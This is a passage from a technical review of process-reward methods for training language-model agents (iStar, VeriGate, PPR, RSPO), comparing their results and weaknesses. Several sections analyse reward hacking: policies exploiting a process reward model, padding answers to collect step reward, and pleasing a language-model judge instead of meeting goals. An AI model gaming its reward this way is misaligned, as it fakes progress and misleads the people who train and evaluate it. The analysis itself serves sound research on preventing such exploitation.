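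Adding a KL penalty to iStar lowered success from 89.1% to 82.8%, which suggests that the penalty limited useful learning. This is the closest published experiment to a test of $\beta$ for a multi-turn agent with a learned step reward, but it compares only two settings, and the paper doesn't give the coefficient. It also can't show whether a penalty would prevent overoptimization, because performance didn't decline in the run without one.

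The OPRL preprint makes two theoretical claims that the later paper omits. One is that the step rewards preserve the best policy, because their sum over a trajectory equals the true utility up to a constant if the PRM has fully minimized its loss. But iStar credits each action only with its own step reward, so this property of the sum does not apply to the training update.

The other claim is that the size of a step reward is at most $c\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $c$ is the reward's scaling constant and $\varepsilon$ is the lowest probability that the old policy gives any action. This bound holds only for positive rewards, since the log-ratio can fall without limit as the PRM's probability for an action approaches zero. The bound is also loose. An action of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about $4\times10^{-20}$, which allows a reward of up to 2.2 at $c=0.05$,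 while the log-ratio of 0.41 in the first section's mug example gives a reward of only 0.02.

### Using PRM scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* gives verified outcomes priority over the PRM, though its experiments cover only mathematics. The method starts from a weakness of GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem if all the sampled answers get the same reward. If each of eight answers is correct with probability $p$, the chance of this is $p^8+(1-p)^8$, which is below 1% at $p=0.5$ but about 66% at $p=0.05$.

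If a group has both right and wrong answers, VeriGate trains only on the verified outcomes. If all the answers are wrong, it credits each step with the sum of the PRM scores for that step and all later steps, standardized across the group. If all are right, it uses neither the outcomes nor the PRM.

The effect of this rule, which the paper calls a gate, is clear from the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over six benchmarks:

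| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verified outcomes only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| PRM only, one combined score per answer | 10.0% |
| The same combined score, with the gate | 26.7% |
| PRM only, with credit for each step | 21.7% |
| VeriGate (credit for each step, with the gate) | 27.8% |

Most of the improvement over the PRM-only methods comes from the gate. VeriGate beats GRPO by 3.0 points here and by 1.6 points with a seven-billion-parameter model. The abstract's figures of about 20% and 12% match the average relative gain across benchmarks, a measure on which low scores have a large influence. A corrected version of GRPO that also used only verified outcomes reached 26.6% with the smaller model.

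The gate uses the PRM on the hardest problems, where the PRM is often least accurate. In the paper's comparison, PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problem sets.

Summing later scores can also reward padding. Suppose two wrong answers have four and eight steps, and the PRM scores every step 0.6. The first step is credited with 2.4 in the shorter answer and 4.8 in the longer one. The paper proves that standardization removes any shift or rescaling that applies equally to all of these sums, but adding steps to one answer changes only that answer's sums. Limits on answer length help contain the padding, and the PRM has no further influence on a problem once one sampled answer is right.

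The paper tested for reward hacking on problems the model almost never solved. The policy trained on a combined PRM score averaged 0.51 under that PRM but only 0.03 under a different one. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that it exploited its PRM less. However, verified success was about 1.7% for the first policy and 1.6% for VeriGate's, so less exploitation did not lead to more correct answers.

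### Letting the outcome set the sign of every step reward

A search agent can make a sensible query and still give the wrong answer. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes PPR, a method for training such agents. Its PRM is a fine-tuned language model that awards each turn a share of the available points, based on principles such as whether the query is suitable. On the paper's own benchmark, which has roughly equal numbers of good and bad examples, the PRM was right only 61.3% of the time.

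The method does not rely on these scores alone. A normalization rule, ReNorm, combines the score $p_t$ of each search turn with the outcome reward $R$, which is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise:

$$r_t=p_t+R-1$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and it can't be negative after a correct answer or positive after a wrong one. The final token also receives $R$, so every successful attempt gets a higher total reward than every failed one.

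One of the paper's examples shows how strongly the outcome affects the step reward. An agent was asked whether King Diamond or Bob Marley is from Europe. It searched for the word "query", got irrelevant pages, and still answered correctly. The PRM gave the search one point out of six. ReNorm converts this score to a reward of about 0.17, so training reinforces the useless search. If the answer had been wrong, the reward would have been −0.83.

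A three-billion-parameter model trained with PPR answered 37.5% of questions correctly on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for one trained with Search-R1, a method that uses only outcomes. With seven billion parameters, the averages were 40.0% and 37.6%. On three of the benchmarks, the smaller PPR model averaged 49.1% with ReNorm and 38.4% with the same PRM but no normalization. Training with the raw step rewards therefore gave worse results than training without step rewards, since Search-R1 averaged 42.9% on these three.

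The agents had at most two or three turns, so they avoided a problem that could appear in longer tasks. Suppose the PRM scores every search turn 0.8. A strategy with three such turns and a 60% success rate earns 3.4 when it succeeds and −0.6 when it fails, or 1.8 on average. A strategy with ten search turns and a 50% success rate earns 9 when it succeeds and −2 when it fails, or 3.5 on average. As with ADOPS, training would favour the strategy that succeeds less often.

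### Exploring with step rewards and training on outcomes

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the step reward a smaller role in *RSPO*, which they tested on ALFWorld and WebShop. RSPO first trains a copy of the agent on step rewards. The copy then attempts tasks and stores its trajectories with outcome rewards in place of step rewards. The original agent trains on outcomes alone, using seven-eighths of its own trajectories and one-eighth from the store, favoring stored trajectories with the highest outcome rewards. The updated agent starts the next cycle.

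If the copy learns to examine mugs endlessly, its failed attempts earn no outcome reward, but if its unusual behaviour leads to a success that the original agent would not have found, the original can learn from it. This takes extra computation, since each cycle trains a copy that doesn't become the final agent.

RSPO also adjusts PPO's clipping for the stored trajectories. Suppose the copy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the original agent's probability is 0.1, so the ratio is 0.2. An ordinary upper limit of 1.2 would leave an incentive to raise the action's probability to 0.6 in one round. RSPO instead centres the limits on the current ratio. With a margin of 0.2, the upper limit is 0.4 and the incentive ends at a probability of 0.2.

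With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers report success rates 5.7% higher than GRPO's on ALFWorld and 5.5% higher on WebShop. The gains over PPO were 8.6% and 12%.

### The conservative settings that remain

| Method | Tested on | KL coefficient | Reference policy for the penalty | Limits on the step reward | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iStar | Agents | 0 | None | Standardized within each group | Best validation score on WebShop and VisualSokoban |
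| VeriGate | Mathematics | 0 | None | Standardized, and used only if all answers are wrong | No rule stated |
| PPR | Search agents with two or three turns | 0.001 for 3B models, 0 for 7B | A reference language model for 3B models | Between −1 and 1, with the sign set by the outcome | Best on a validation set, with a save every 50 updates |
| RSPO | Agents | A penalty with weight $\beta$ | A reference language model | Between −1 and 1, and absent from the final agent's objective | – |

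All four methods clip probability ratios, so dropping the KL penalty still leaves some limit on the policy. Standardization also limits how much one extreme step reward can count, since among 80 steps none can be more than about nine standard deviations above the average. But it does not limit how often the agent can repeat an overrated action.

Among iStar, VeriGate and PPR, only iStar compares training with and without a KL penalty. VeriGate's comparisons isolate the effect of the gate, and PPR's isolate that of the normalization. PPR uses its two KL coefficients with different model sizes, so comparing those runs doesn't show what the penalty does. None of the three papers tests how much its results depend on the choice of checkpoint.

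### When the policy stays ahead of the PRM

An updated PRM can still lag behind the policy. iStar trains its PRM on attempts the policy has already made, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the PRM scores a batch before or after training on it. If scoring comes first, a new exploit can earn reward before the PRM has been trained on the outcomes of the attempts that used it.

The PRM also has less to learn from as the agent improves. If the agent succeeded 86.5% of the time on every task, about 31% of groups would contain eight successes and no failure to pair them with. The share would be higher if some tasks were easier than others. Groups in which every attempt fails provide no pairs either.

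In both cases the outcome part of iStar's advantage is zero, but the step part remains. Standardization scales this part to its usual size even when the step rewards hardly differ. If the policy nearly matches the PRM and the remaining log-ratios are mostly noise, training will amplify that noise. The rescaling also weakens the built-in limit on implicit rewards described above.

Updating an implicit PRM also doesn't necessarily stop it from rewarding useless actions that are common in successful attempts. Comparing attempts that differ only in one of these actions would reveal the mistake, but iStar doesn't collect such comparisons.

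### Errors in the outcome check

Relying more on verified outcomes makes the checker's errors more damaging. If VeriGate's checker wrongly accepts one of eight wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4. The gate also switches off the PRM, which might have given the accepted answer a low score.

PPR has the opposite problem when a correct answer is worded differently from the reference. Exact matching marks the answer wrong, and ReNorm then gives every search turn zero or a negative reward. RSPO preferentially reuses trajectories with high outcome rewards, so it is more likely to train repeatedly on a false success. Similar errors preceded the collapse of PURE's run with doubled process rewards, so adding verified outcomes does not guarantee stability.

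### Tasks without a reliable check

VeriGate, PPR and RSPO all need an outcome reward reliable enough to take priority over the step reward. Without one, VeriGate would have to rely on its PRM for every problem, and the version that did so, without the gate, performed worse than ordinary GRPO. PPR's ReNorm would have nothing to set the sign of its step rewards, and RSPO would have no true reward to replace the step reward.

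iStar can use any judge that ranks attempts, as it did in SOTOPIA. But the judge then becomes another learned reward that the policy can exploit, and updating the PRM only makes it follow that judge more closely. SOTOPIA's test scores also came from GPT-4o, so they can't rule out that the agents learned to please a language-model judge instead of pursuing their goals better. Testing that would require people to rate conversations from several checkpoints.
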